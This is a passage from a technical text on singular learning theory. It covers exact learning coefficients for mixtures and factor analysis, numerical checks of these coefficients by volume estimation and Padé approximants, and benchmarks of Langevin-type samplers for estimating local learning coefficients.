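where aᵢ is the weight of component i and bᵢ its mean. Since no weight is negative, the terms in the bracket can't cancel, and we can replace the squared bracket by the sum of the aᵢ²bᵢ⁴. Each of these contributes 1/4 where bᵢ = 0, so again λ = (H + 1)/4. Where a spare component has weight zero and a nonzero mean, it contributes 1/2 instead.

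Normal mixtures and tanh networks both have Vandermonde matrix type singularities, but their learning coefficients can differ because mixture weights cannot be negative. Output weights in a tanh network can have either sign, so three spare units that duplicate a true one can cancel each other's second-order effects, and they add only 2/3 to λ. Three spare mixture components add 3/4. A formula that ignores the signs of the weights would therefore give 7/6 for four normal components instead of the correct 5/4.

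### Factor analysis

Factor analysis explains the correlations among p observed variables by k hidden ones, called factors. Each observed variable is a linear combination of the factors plus its own independent normal noise. With means of zero, the data are normal with covariance matrix

Σ = LLᵀ + D,

where L is a p × k matrix of loadings and D is a diagonal matrix of positive noise variances. Rotating the factors changes L but not LLᵀ. Discounting these rotations, the model has dimension

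d_k = p(k + 1) − k(k − 1)/2,

as long as this doesn't exceed p(p + 1)/2, the number of free entries in a covariance matrix.

Suppose the true covariance matrix needs only r factors and is generic, which excludes a set of special matrices of volume zero. The theorem of Drton and colleagues, from November 2025, gives m = 1 and

λ = [p(k + 2) + r(p − k + 1)]/4.

The formula is easier to interpret in the equivalent form

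λ = d_r/2 + (p − r)(k − r)/4.

Each dimension of the true r-factor model contributes 1/2 to the learning coefficient. The k − r spare factors have (p − r)(k − r) loadings left after rotation, and each of these loadings contributes 1/4.

For four variables, one factor and no true factors, λ = 4 × 3/4 = 3. Half the dimension would be 8/2 = 4. For six variables, the values are:

| Factors in the model | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
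|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9/2 | 6 | | |
| 2 | 6 | 29/4 | 17/2 | |
| 3 | 15/2 | 17/2 | 19/2 | 21/2 |

The last entry in each row is the BIC's value, d_k/2. Drton and Plummer's criterion for choosing a model needs exactly such a table.

### How the proof works

K is comparable to the sum of squared differences between the entries of Σ and those of the true covariance matrix. Each diagonal entry contains its own noise variance, so the p diagonal differences can replace the noise variances as coordinates. They contribute p/2 to the learning coefficient, leaving only the off-diagonal entries of LLᵀ to analyze.

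When r = 0 and k = 1, the products ℓᵢℓⱼ of different loadings generate the ideal. For p = 3 these are the slopes ab, ac and bc, for which the Newton polyhedron gave 3/4. For general p the polyhedron gives p/4, so λ = p/2 + p/4 = 3p/4.

With more factors, the off-diagonal entries are still homogeneous of degree two in the loadings, so the smallest coefficient is at L = 0. After blowing up that point, K vanishes to order 4 and the Jacobian to order pk − 1, which gives pk/4 as a candidate for the coefficient. An induction on k shows that the other candidates are larger when k is at most p − 2.

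For r > 0, a rotation separates the loadings into those of an r-factor model and the spare ones. Each generator becomes a sum of one term from each group. The inequality (x + y)² ≤ 2x² + 2y² then bounds K above by a sum of terms in separate parameters, and the sum rule gives λ ≤ d_r/2 + (p − r)(k − r)/4.

Proving equality is harder, and the paper's general argument has a gap. It writes the change in each noise variance as a square, so it covers only noise variances at or above their true values. When a noise variance is below its true value, a spare factor can make up the difference. This omission matters when k is large. The paper states the theorem for all p ≥ k ≥ r, but for three variables, two factors and one true factor, the formula gives 7/2, while a separate calculation in the same paper gives 3.

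Separate arguments prove the formula for r = 0 and r = 1 when k is at most p − 2, and for r = k when d_k is at most p(p + 1)/2. These cases cover every entry in the table for six variables except 19/2.

### Special covariance matrices

The word "generic" is necessary even with one factor. The learning coefficient then depends on how many variables the true factor affects:

| Nonzero true loadings | λ | λ for p = 4 |
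|---|---|---|
| Three or more | p | 4 |
| Two | p − 1/2 | 7/2 |
| One or none | 3p/4 | 3 |

With three nonzero loadings, the covariances determine the loadings up to a common sign. For example, ℓ₁² = σ₁₂σ₁₃/σ₂₃, where σᵢⱼ is the covariance of variables i and j. The model is then regular near each of the two true parameters.

With two nonzero loadings, the data determine only their product ℓ₁ℓ₂. Doubling ℓ₁ and halving ℓ₂ leaves the covariance between the two variables unchanged, and the noise variances can offset the change on the diagonal as long as they stay positive. The parameters can therefore vary in one direction without changing the distribution, which lowers λ by 1/2.

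If only one loading is nonzero, the factor affects a single variable and cannot be distinguished from that variable's noise. The covariance matrix is then diagonal, so this is the case r = 0.

### Other solved families

Restricted Boltzmann machines are two-layer networks of random units, with connections only between the layers. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues include them in a list of exactly solved models, citing a 2013 paper by Aoyagi. The list also includes mixtures, but the paper cited for them, by Yamazaki and Watanabe in 2003, has "upper bounds" in its title, so a family's place on the list doesn't guarantee an exact learning coefficient for every true distribution.

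Latent Dirichlet allocation describes each document as a mixture of topics, each with its own distribution over words. Naoki Hayashi derived the model's exact learning coefficient in 2021 by relating it to matrix factorisation. For mixtures of binomial distributions, Kurumadani gives an upper bound on the coefficient based on smooth true parameters.

| Family | Value |
|---|---|
| Latent Dirichlet allocation | Exact |
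| Latent trees of binary variables | Exact (Zwiernik's formula) |
| Restricted Boltzmann machines | Listed as exact |
| Poisson mixtures with fixed weights and one true component | Exact |
| Binomial mixtures with free weights | Upper bound |

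## Checking answers by numerical integration

Estimating λ from the volume V(ε) works well on small examples. When K has a formula and only two to four parameters, a computer can check a hand-computed λ this way in seconds. The exercise set *Singular learning theory* calls the method "completely intractable" in practice, which is true for networks with many weights.

### Three procedures

The first procedure measures volume.

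1. Draw N random points from the prior, or lay a grid over the parameter space, and compute K at each point.
2. Choose tolerances ε that fall by a constant factor, such as 10⁻², 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴.
3. For each tolerance, take the fraction of points with K ≤ ε as the estimate of V(ε).
4. Plot log V against log ε and fit the slope, which should approach λ.

The second procedure integrates e^(−nK).

1. Choose growing values of n.
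2. For each one, compute Z(n), the integral of e^(−nK) times the prior density. With random points from the prior, this is the average of e^(−nK).
3. Plot −log Z against log n and fit the slope, which again should approach λ.

The third procedure needs no fit.

1. Choose a large n and give each point from the prior the weight e^(−nK).
2. Compute the weighted average of K.
3. Multiply it by n. The result should be close to λ.

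The third procedure works because the derivative of −log Z with respect to n is the weighted average of K. Multiplying by n gives the derivative with respect to log n, which is the exact local slope of the second procedure's curve. When V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the values of nK under this weighting follow a gamma distribution whose mean and variance both equal λ. With 10,000 independent draws from the weighted density, the standard error for λ = 1/2 is about 0.007.

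Grid estimates can go wrong near the zeros of K. For K = a²b² on the square [−1, 1]², a grid with 1,001 points per axis, including 0, has 2,001 points on the two axes, where K = 0. The estimated fraction of the square with K < ε therefore never falls below about 0.002, and the fitted slope drops to 0 as ε shrinks. Shifting the grid by half a step removes these points, but the shifted grid still misses the ends of the region's arms when √ε is less than half a step, which here means ε below about 10⁻⁶.

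### The bias from a logarithm

The exact area for a²b² is 2√ε(2 + log(1/ε)), so the local slope of log V is

1/2 − 1/(2 + log(1/ε)).

A fit gives 0.41 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.45 at ε = 10⁻⁸. It would reach 0.49 only at about ε = 3 × 10⁻⁴³.

The other two procedures have the same bias. Apart from an exponentially small term,

Z(n) = 0.443 n^(−1/2) (log n + 1.96),

and n times the weighted average of K is 1/2 − 1/(log n + 1.96). This is 0.41 for n = 10⁴ and 0.45 for n = 10⁸.

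Sampling more points reduces the standard error but does not remove the bias. Of a million random points, about 56,000 have K ≤ 10⁻⁴ and about 1,000 have K ≤ 10⁻⁸. The slope between these two tolerances is 0.435 with a standard error of 0.003, which puts it about twenty standard errors from the true value.

The remedy is to fit the logarithm as well, with

V(ε) = ε^λ (A + B log(1/ε)).

The exact areas at ε = 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸ are 0.2242, 0.03163 and 0.004084. Dividing each by √ε gives 22.42, 31.63 and 40.84. These values rise in equal steps of 9.21, so they grow linearly in log(1/ε), which means m = 2. With m = 1 they would level off, and with m = 3 they would grow like the square of log(1/ε).

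Solving for λ from only these three areas also gives a second answer, 0.37. We can reject it because it makes B negative, and the formula would then give a negative volume at small ε. With a million random points, the three-tolerance fit has a standard error of about 0.014, four times that of the straight-line fit, but the estimate now centres on 1/2.

Fitting log V against log ε and log log(1/ε) is less accurate because it leaves out the constant 2 added to the logarithm. The same three areas give λ = 0.49 and m = 1.75, which still indicates m = 2.

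The third procedure allows another correction if the integrals are accurate. Let M be n times the weighted average of K and S be n² times its weighted variance. For a²b², M − S is the square of the bias in M. At n = 10⁴, M is 0.4105 and S is 0.4025. The square root of M − S is 0.0895, and adding it to M gives 0.500. This correction assumes m = 2.

### Losses without a logarithm

The fit is much better for w₁²w₂⁴, whose area is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The table compares its local slopes with those of a²b² and the cusp loss, (b² − a³)².

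| ε | a²b² | w₁²w₂⁴ | (b² − a³)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.411 | 0.237 | 0.391 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.451 | 0.249 | 0.407 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.466 | 0.250 | 0.412 |
| Limit λ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 5/12 |
| m | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each time ε falls by a factor of 10,000, the error for w₁²w₂⁴ falls by a factor of about ten. Graziani provides more test cases like this one. If the mean is ba^r with r ≥ 2 and the true value is 0, then λ = 1/(2r) and m = 1.

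The cusp also has m = 1, but its slope converges slowly because the two exponents in its area, 5/12 and 1/2, are close together. Someone who missed the decisive chart in the cusp's resolution would get λ = 1/2. They might then see a slope of 0.39 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and attribute the gap to a logarithm, since a²b² has almost the same slope there. The two slopes have separated by ε = 10⁻⁸, so checking how the slope changes, as well as its value, can expose the mistake.

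### A true parameter near a singular one

A slope can also stay constant over many tolerances and still be wrong. In the normal model with mean w³, λ is 1/6 if the true parameter w₀ is 0 and 1/2 otherwise. For w₀ = 0.1 and a uniform prior on [−1, 1], the first and third procedures give:

| ε | Slope of log V | n | n × average of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.167 | 10⁴ | 0.170 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.172 | 10⁵ | 0.200 |
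| 10⁻⁶ | 0.266 | 10⁶ | 0.461 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.544 | 10⁷ | 0.666 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.504 | 10⁸ | 0.506 |

Someone who stopped at ε = 10⁻⁴ would confidently report 1/6 and miss the change in slope near ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is the value of K at the singular parameter w = 0.

As the slope rises from 1/6 to 1/2, it becomes infinite at ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷, where one end of the region passes through w = 0. Because w³ is flat there, a tiny change in ε moves that end a long way. The weighted average spreads this spike over a range of n, so it overshoots 1/2 and reaches 0.666 at n = 10⁷, which on its own could be mistaken for 2/3.

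A safeguard is to find the singular parameters near the true one, compute K at each, and extend the fit to tolerances well below those values.

### Using a sample in place of K

If the true distribution is available only through data, the natural substitute for K is its sample version,

Kₙ(w) = the average of log[q(xᵢ)/p(xᵢ|w)] over the n observations.

For the cubic model with true mean 0, this is

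Kₙ(w) = w⁶/2 − x̄w³,

where x̄ is the sample mean. Unlike K, it is negative for some parameters. With 1,000 observations, x̄ is typically about 0.03 in size. Kₙ is then at or below zero on an interval of length 0.40, so the measured volume never falls below 0.40 and the slope goes to 0.

Subtracting the minimum of Kₙ doesn't recover 1/6 either. It gives (w³ − x̄)²/2, which is the K of a model whose true parameter is the cube root of x̄. Since x̄ is almost never 0, the slope at very small ε is 1/2. The slope changes to this value near ε = x̄²/2, which is about 1/(2n), so we can't use the sample to learn how the volume behaves at smaller tolerances.

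Watanabe's estimator stays above this limit by weighting parameters with e^(−βnKₙ), where β = 1/log n. To estimate λ, it subtracts Kₙ at the true parameter from the weighted average of Kₙ, then multiplies the result by βn. Suppose x̄ is one standard deviation from 0. With β = 1, the estimate for the cubic model is −0.04 at every n, but a learning coefficient can't be negative. With β = 1/log n, the estimate is 0.14 for a thousand observations and 0.15 for a million, close to the correct 1/6. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) prints the estimator with a factor of 1/β where it should have β. For a thousand observations, this mistake would make the estimate 48 times too large.

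*Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* tests several such estimators on a mixture of two normal distributions with a free weight and two free means. The true distribution is a single normal, and the exact λ is 0.75. One estimator uses β² times the weighted variance of the log-likelihood. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, it averaged 0.835 with 50 observations per dataset and 0.764 with 1,000.

The standard deviation across datasets stayed near 0.14, because the random error shrinks only like 1/√(log n). Averaging over a hundred simulated datasets cuts this error by a factor of ten, which works much better than enlarging a single dataset.

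The paper also compares the average log-likelihood at two values of β, which avoids having to know the log-likelihood at the true parameter. With separate sampling runs at β = 1/log n and 2/log n, the estimate for 1,000 observations averaged 0.777. A version that needs less computation reweights one run to imitate the other, and its estimate averaged 1.026. Reweighting fails when few of the original points fall where the new density is concentrated. The same problem affects the second and third procedures if they reuse one set of points for every n. Once n is very large, the point with the smallest K carries almost all the weight, and the third procedure returns n times that K, which grows without limit.

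### Cost and rare events

A grid with 1,000 points per axis has a million points for two parameters and a trillion for four. If we sample points at random, the number we need depends on V(ε) instead of the number of parameters. When k of the points fall in the region K ≤ ε, the relative error of the volume estimate is about 1/√k, so we need about 100/V(ε) points for an error of 10%.

For the regression whose two slopes are ab and cd, both with true value 0, K is proportional to a²b² + c²d², with λ = 1 and m = 3. The region K ≤ ε fills 0.26% of the parameter space at ε = 10⁻⁴ but less than a millionth at 10⁻⁸, so about one of a million points would fall inside. The bias is also larger than for a²b², because m is larger. The local slope is 0.83 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and still only 0.90 at 10⁻⁸.

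When the experiment is repeated, discarding runs in which no point falls inside makes the average volume too large at small tolerances and the slope too shallow.

Nested sampling reaches much smaller volumes. John Skilling introduced it to compute Bayesian marginal likelihoods, and *A comparison of Bayesian sampling algorithms for high-dimensional particle physics and cosmology* (2024) recommends it where ordinary numerical integration fails. For a volume check, it works as follows:

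1. Draw N points from the prior.
2. Remove the point with the largest K and record that value as ε.
3. Replace it with a new draw from the prior, restricted to parameters with K below ε.
4. Repeat, and plot the estimated log V against log ε.

On average, each step multiplies the volume V by N/(N + 1), as *Nested Sampling* (2026) derives, and lowers log V by 1/N. With N = 1,000 points, the volume reaches 10⁻¹² after about 27,600 steps, and the standard error of log V is then about 0.17. Plain random sampling would need 10¹⁴ points to put a hundred inside a region that small. The third step is the difficult one, because the restricted draws must be independent for the error estimate to hold, and drawing from the whole prior until a point qualifies becomes slow as V shrinks.

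For larger models, Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure how far they can move from a chosen parameter in random directions before a cost function exceeds a cutoff. With d parameters, the volume of the region within the cutoff is proportional to the average of the d-th power of this distance. A direction in which the region extends twice as far counts 16 times as much when d = 4, but about 10³⁰¹ times as much when d = 1,000. A small sample of directions almost always misses the few that contain most of the volume, so the estimate, though unbiased, is very likely to be "millions of orders of magnitude too small".

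They improve it by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the change. For the language model Pythia 31M, they estimate that a random initialisation has a chance of about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸) of behaving almost like the trained network, which is too small to measure by direct counting.

### Finding the pole numerically

We can estimate λ from the zeta function without counting points at small tolerances. The function's largest pole is −λ, but the integral that defines the function converges only to the right of that pole. A Padé approximant, a ratio of two polynomials fitted to a function, can extend the values past this region. Iriguchi and Watanabe (2007), in *Estimation of Poles of Zeta Function in Learning Theory Using Padé Approximation*, proposed this as a replacement for blow-ups in complicated models and tested it in experiments.

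*Analytic continuation by averaging Padé approximants* (2015), a physics paper, describes a standard way to fit the ratio. The method uses as many values of the function as there are unknown coefficients, and solves the linear equations that make the ratio match each value. For a²b² on the square, ζ(0) = 1, ζ(1) = 1/9 and ζ(2) = 1/25. Fitting the ratio p/(z² + qz + r) to these values gives p = r = 1/4 and q = 1. The denominator is then (z + 1/2)², so the ratio has a pole of order 2 at −1/2, which gives the correct λ and m.

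This example is unusually easy because its zeta function is itself a ratio of polynomials, but the fit is still sensitive to small errors. If the value of ζ(2) is 0.1% too high, the double pole splits into two simple poles at −0.455 and −0.552. If it is 0.1% too low, the poles become a complex pair near −0.497 ± 0.048i. In both cases their average stays close to −1/2, so two poles close together suggest that m may be 2.

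The sensitivity arises because the zeta function at positive z depends mainly on parameters where K is large. The region K ≤ 10⁻⁴ contributes less than 0.00001 to ζ(1), although that region alone determines λ. The integration must therefore be accurate, and sampling random points is rarely accurate enough. Errors can also create false poles, but a nearby zero of the numerator usually almost cancels each one.

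### What a match can show

The Newton polyhedron recipe wrongly gives λ = 1 for (x − y)², since the slope of log V on the square is 0.499 at ε = 10⁻⁴. A logarithmic factor could not explain the gap, because it would lower the slope by at most a few tenths at this tolerance, and the slope would rise visibly as ε fell.

We can test a proposed λ and m by dividing V(ε) by ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) and checking whether the ratio levels off as ε shrinks. For monomial losses, *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) proves that the ratio stays between two positive constants for small enough ε, and gives an upper bound of the same form for the integral of e^(−nK). If the proposed λ is too large by δ, the ratio grows like ε^(−δ).

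This growth is slow when two candidates are close. Between ε = 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹², an error of 1/12 in λ changes the ratio by a factor of 4.6, and an error of 1/24, the difference between 15/8 and 11/6, changes it by a factor of 2.2. Over the same range, log(1/ε) triples, so a wrong m can hide a wrong λ. A match is therefore evidence only against alternatives that would have produced a visibly different curve.

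A match also supports the answer only at the tolerances tested. A small region with a lower local coefficient may contribute almost no volume until ε is far smaller than any value a computer can sample, as in the tanh network with 100 hidden units.

Exact algorithms can separate fractions that numerical integration can't. From the output of their two-parameter algorithm, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues noticed that every value they computed for one family of networks fits a single formula,

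λ = 3(r − 1)/(4(r^L − 1)),

where L is the number of layers and r is the power used as the activation function. For r = 2, the values for one to five layers are 3/4, 1/4, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124. The formula is a pattern in the computed cases, not a theorem, but it would be hard to spot from decimals with errors of even a few per cent.

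## Testing samplers against known values

In a large network, almost no points drawn at random from the prior fall near a true parameter, so we can't measure λ by counting the ones that do. The usual alternative is to start a random walk at a chosen parameter w* and estimate λ from the average loss along the walk. We can test this method on models whose exact learning coefficients are known.

### The estimator

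Let Lₙ(w) be the average of −log p(xᵢ|w) over n observations. A sampler draws parameters from the density proportional to e^(−nβLₙ(w)) times the prior, and the estimate is

λ̂ = nβ (average of Lₙ over the sampled parameters − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

With K in place of Lₙ, this is the weighted average used for numerical integration, and it tends to λ as n grows. With a real sample, n times the excess loss near the true parameters is nK − √(nK) ξₙ, where ξₙ is a random term whose size doesn't grow with n. Write t for nβK. Then nβ times the excess loss is

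t − √β √t ξₙ.

As n grows, β goes to zero and the random term disappears. Since nβ = n/log n still goes to infinity, the samples concentrate around the true parameters. Watanabe's theorem shows that λ̂ is asymptotically unbiased, with a random error of order 1/√(log n).

For a normal distribution with true mean 0 and a flat prior, we can compute the estimate exactly. At the true parameter it is

λ̂ = 1/2 − βZ²/2,

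where Z is a standard normal variable. Its average is (1 − β)/2, which is 0.43 for a thousand observations and 0.46 for a million. With β = 1 the average would be 0. If we subtract the loss at the sample mean, where the loss is smallest, the estimate is exactly 1/2.

In *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (2023), the first version of *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Murfet and Wei made the estimator local by multiplying the density by e^(−γ‖w − w*‖²/2), which pulls the samples towards w*. Watanabe's theorem needs a closed and bounded neighbourhood in which no true parameter has a smaller coefficient than w*, but this factor is positive everywhere. In a later version, Lau and colleagues conjecture that the estimate still converges to the local coefficient under some conditions on γ, and leave those conditions for later work.

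The gap matters even in one dimension, as in the normal model with mean (w + 1)(w − 1)², whose local coefficients are 1/2 at w = −1 and 1/4 at w = 1. With w* = −1, γ = 1, a flat prior and a million observations, about 84% of the target density lies near w = 1, so a perfect sampler would return a value close to 1/4. A real chain started at −1 returns about 1/2, but only because it fails to explore the whole density. Its chance of crossing the barrier between the two points is around e^(−50,000).

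### Step size and confinement

The basic sampler is Langevin dynamics. Each step moves w by

−(ε/2) [nβ∇Lₙ(w) + γ(w − w*)] + normal noise with variance ε,

where ε is the step size. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) computes the gradient from a small random batch of the data, which makes it much cheaper on large datasets.

Suppose that nβK equals hw²/2 in some direction, so that this direction should contribute 1/2 to the estimate. If we ignore γ and the noise from batches, a chain that starts at w = 0 contributes, after T steps,

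½ × [1 − (1 − εh/2)^(2T)] / (1 − εh/4).

A direction's contribution is too small unless εhT is well above 1, too large when εh is not small, and infinite once εh reaches 4. The same step size ε has to suit every direction. For their largest networks, Lau and colleagues used ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸ and T = 50,000 steps. With those settings, a direction's contribution is accurate only if h is well above 1,000 and well below 2 × 10⁸.

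A Langevin chain takes longer to explore degenerate directions because the samples spread more widely along them, and the time needed to cover a distance grows with its square. The samples spread over a width of about (nβ)^(−1/2) if K grows like w², and about (nβ)^(−1/4) if it grows like w⁴. For a million observations, nβ is about 72,000, so the quartic direction takes about 270 times as many steps as the quadratic one.

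Quartic directions can also make the chain diverge. If nβK = cw⁴ and w² is greater than 1/(εc), the gradient step overshoots zero and lands farther from it than it started. The next step overshoots by more, and w soon overflows.

Lau and colleagues recommend a diagnostic from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which corrects discretisation errors by rejecting some steps. They compute MALA's acceptance probability without rejecting any steps, and tune the step size ε until this probability averages between 0.9 and 0.95. If the average is below this range, ε should be reduced, although their paper states the opposite.

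The confinement strength γ can also distort the estimate. Lau, Murfet and Wei's first version uses the two-parameter loss

K = (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴

as an example. Its local coefficient is 1/2 on the line w₁ = 1. Near the origin, K is about the eighth power of the distance r, so the area where K ≤ ε scales as ε^(1/4) and the coefficient is 1/4. If we replace K by r⁸ and take n to be a million, a perfect sampler at the origin returns 0.246 with γ = 1, 0.215 with γ = 10 and 0.05 with γ = 100. The strongest confinement keeps the samples where the loss is almost zero.

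The same version reports a test at two critical points with known coefficients. Individual estimates vary, but their averages are in the right order, which was the paper's stated goal.

### Reduced-rank regression and mixtures

For reduced-rank regression, *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* averages Toru Imai's variance estimator over 100 simulated datasets and compares the results with the exact values for a network with six inputs and six outputs. Each cell below gives the exact value first and the estimate second.

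| True rank | 1 hidden unit | 2 hidden units | 3 hidden units | 4 hidden units | 5 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5, 5.50 | 8, 7.91 | 10, 9.92 | 12, 11.75 | 13.5, 13.32 |
| 2 | | 10, 10.01 | 12, 11.75 | 13.5, 13.30 | 15, 14.65 |
| 3 | | | 13.5, 13.49 | 15, 14.79 | 16, 15.81 |
| 4 | | | | 16, 16.02 | 17, 16.79 |
| 5 | | | | | 17.5, 17.35 |

No estimate is off by more than 2.4%. When the number of hidden units equals the true rank, four of the five estimates are within 0.02 of the exact value. When the network has spare units, all ten estimates are 0.08 to 0.35 too low. The average shortfall is 0.23 where m = 2 and 0.16 where m = 1, which fits the downward bias from a logarithm. The paper gives the size of each dataset as 10,000 in the text and 2,000 in the table's caption, so we can't calculate the expected bias precisely.

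Imai's test on binomial mixtures went less well, although the paper doesn't present it that way. Only upper bounds on λ were available:

| True components | Components in the model | Smaller upper bound | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.25 | 1.66 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.75 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.20 |

The paper notes that most estimates lie between this bound and a looser one. Those estimates are too high, because λ can't exceed either bound. With four components and one true component, the error is at least 33%. The prior may be partly responsible, because it is uniform on the log-odds from minus infinity to infinity. Its total mass is therefore infinite, and the theory does not cover such a prior.

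Takio and Suzuki (2025) propose a third estimator in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*. It still uses the average loss at β = 1/log n, but subtracts the empirical loss instead of the loss at a parameter. The empirical loss is their name for the loss of the Bayesian predictive distribution on the training data. This distribution averages p(x|w) over the ordinary posterior, with β = 1, so the method needs samples at two values of β.

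The test used 750 observations from a Poisson distribution with mean 3. The model mixes two Poisson distributions, and the exact learning coefficient λ is 0.75.

| Estimator | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Average losses at β = 1/log n and 1.5/log n | 0.777 | 0.230 |
| Average losses at β = 1/log n and 5/log n | 0.773 | 0.086 |
| Average losses at β = 1/log n and 1000/log n | 0.808 | 0.085 |
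| Variance (Imai) | 0.754 | 0.131 |
| Empirical loss | 0.758 | 0.066 |

The first three rows compare the average loss at two values of β, as Watanabe proposed. In the third row, the larger β is about 150, so those samples stay very close to the best-fitting parameter. That row therefore approximates the λ̂ we would get by subtracting the loss at a trained minimum. In this singular model, the estimate is 8% too high.

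Takio and Suzuki also looked for the source of the smaller spread. Across datasets, the average loss and the empirical loss (both times n) each have a variance above 300, but most of this randomness is common to both, so their difference has a variance of only 0.27. The two-temperature estimators have similar differences in the numerator but divide by a smaller number when the two values of β are close. With β = 1/log n and 1.5/log n, the squared denominator is 4.9, compared with 43.8 for the empirical-loss estimator.

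The variance estimator is also more sensitive to a bad sampling run. For a mixture of four normal components fitted to 1,500 standard normal observations, λ is 5/4. In one run the chain produced outliers, and the variance estimator returned 4.07, while the empirical-loss estimator returned 1.59. In the runs immediately before and after it, both estimators were within 0.07 of 5/4. An outlier's effect on a variance grows with the square of its distance, rather than in proportion to the distance as it does for an average.

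### Deep linear networks at random parameters

Lau and colleagues ran the largest of the early tests, on deep linear networks with about a thousand to a hundred million parameters. Furman and Lau give a fuller account of it. For each network, they:

1. drew the number of layers and the width of each layer at random;
2. filled each weight matrix with standard normal entries and, with probability 1/2, reduced the matrix to a random rank;
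3. used the resulting parameter as w* and generated 100,000 or a million inputs with outputs from the same network;
4. ran SGLD for 10,000 or 50,000 steps with batches of 500, and averaged the loss over the last tenth of the run;
5. compared the estimate with Aoyagi's exact coefficient.

Each size had about 100 networks, except the largest, which had 54. Some runs diverged and returned no estimate. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the remaining estimates follow the exact values closely, whether w* is the true parameter or the result of 50,000 steps of ordinary training.

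The outputs contain no noise, which makes the test easier than most applications. The loss and its gradient are exactly zero at the true parameter on every batch. The random term ξₙ, the reason for choosing β = 1/log n, is also absent. The test therefore checks how well the sampler explores the loss, but not how well the estimator works on noisy data.

Hitchcock and Hoogland found a flaw in the reference values. Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, but the sampler measures the local coefficient at w*. The global coefficient is only a lower bound on the local one at a randomly generated parameter. Furman and Lau had acknowledged that the two could differ but expected them to be close.

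For matrices of width 100, if one has rank 50 and the others are invertible, the entries of the product can vary independently near w*, so the local coefficient is 100²/2 = 5,000. The global coefficient is 4,687.5 for two matrices and 4,437.5 for ten. Compared with the global coefficient, a correct estimate of the local one would look 7% too high for two matrices and 13% too high for ten. An estimate that matched the global coefficient for ten matrices would be 11% too low. Errors of this size are hard to see on logarithmic axes, so the test is better evidence that the estimator scales correctly with network size than that it is accurate at any one point.

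### Special and generic points

Hitchcock and Hoogland removed the flaw by constructing parameters whose local learning coefficient they could compute. They gave all the layers of a network the same width and started with matrices of zeros and ones, with at most one 1 in each row and column. They then applied a random change of basis to every layer, which made the weights look more like those of a trained network.

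The tests use two kinds of parameter. Special parameters start with ones in the same r diagonal positions of every matrix. Their local coefficient equals the global one, and their networks have up to 100 million weights. For generic parameters, each matrix has its own random rank and shuffled rows and columns, and the rank pattern determines the local coefficient. These networks have at most about 10,000 weights.

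The benchmark compares five samplers:

- SGLD;
- RMSPropSGLD, which gives each weight its own step size, smaller where recent gradients have been large;
- AdamSGLD, which does the same and also averages recent gradients;
- SGHMC, which adds momentum and friction;
- SGNHT, which adds momentum and adjusts the friction automatically.

Each experiment covers 100 networks, with a million observations, 50,000 steps and γ = 1. The main score is the relative error (λ − λ̂)/λ, which is positive when the estimate is too low.

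To save computation, Hitchcock and Hoogland subtract the loss of w* on the first batch of 500 observations instead of on the full dataset. The estimator multiplies any chance error in that batch by nβ, about 72,000, so the shortcut is safe to copy only if the outputs have very little noise.

At special parameters, every sampler reaches an average relative error of about zero at some step size, but a large share of SGLD runs explode at those step sizes. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD are accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates vary less. Their advantage is clear at one million and ten million parameters, smaller at 100 million, and uncertain at 100,000.

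Many applications only compare coefficients, for example at different stages of training, so Hitchcock and Hoogland also measure how often a sampler ranks two networks correctly. In the larger models, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD again do well over the widest range of step sizes, and they start to rank networks correctly at step sizes too small for accurate values. Ranking these networks is easier than the comparisons most applications require. The coefficient grows roughly with the square of the width, and the widths in the ten-million class vary by a factor of four, so the coefficients of many pairs differ by a large factor. The coefficients of two checkpoints of the same network may differ by only a few per cent.

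**Special against generic.** On the small networks, where both kinds of parameter are available, all five samplers give more variable estimates at special parameters. Their biases differ:

| Sampler | Special parameters | Generic parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Too low | Accurate |
| RMSPropSGLD, AdamSGLD | Accurate or slightly high | Too high |
| SGHMC, SGNHT | Accurate on average | Accurate, with less spread |

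A larger step size doesn't fix SGLD at special parameters, because more runs diverge before the estimates improve much. The calculations above suggest that this happens because the steepest directions limit the step size, and at that step size the chain has too little time to explore the degenerate directions.

Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the high readings of the adaptive samplers. A missing correction term may contribute. An exact sampler needs this term when the step size depends on the current position, and their pseudocode doesn't include it. Without it, a chain with small steps samples the target density divided by the local step size. Since the step size is smallest where gradients are large, the chain spends too much time in steep places, where the loss is higher. In the extreme case where the step size is inversely proportional to the current gradient, a quadratic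 direction contributes 1 to the estimate instead of 1/2. A slow moving average of past gradients weakens this effect. The missing term also doesn't explain why the bias is much smaller at special parameters.

The ranking of samplers thus depends on the test. SGHMC and SGNHT do best across generic and special parameters on small networks, while RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD do best at special parameters on large ones. Nobody has compared the samplers at generic parameters in large networks, where computing the exact local coefficient takes too long.

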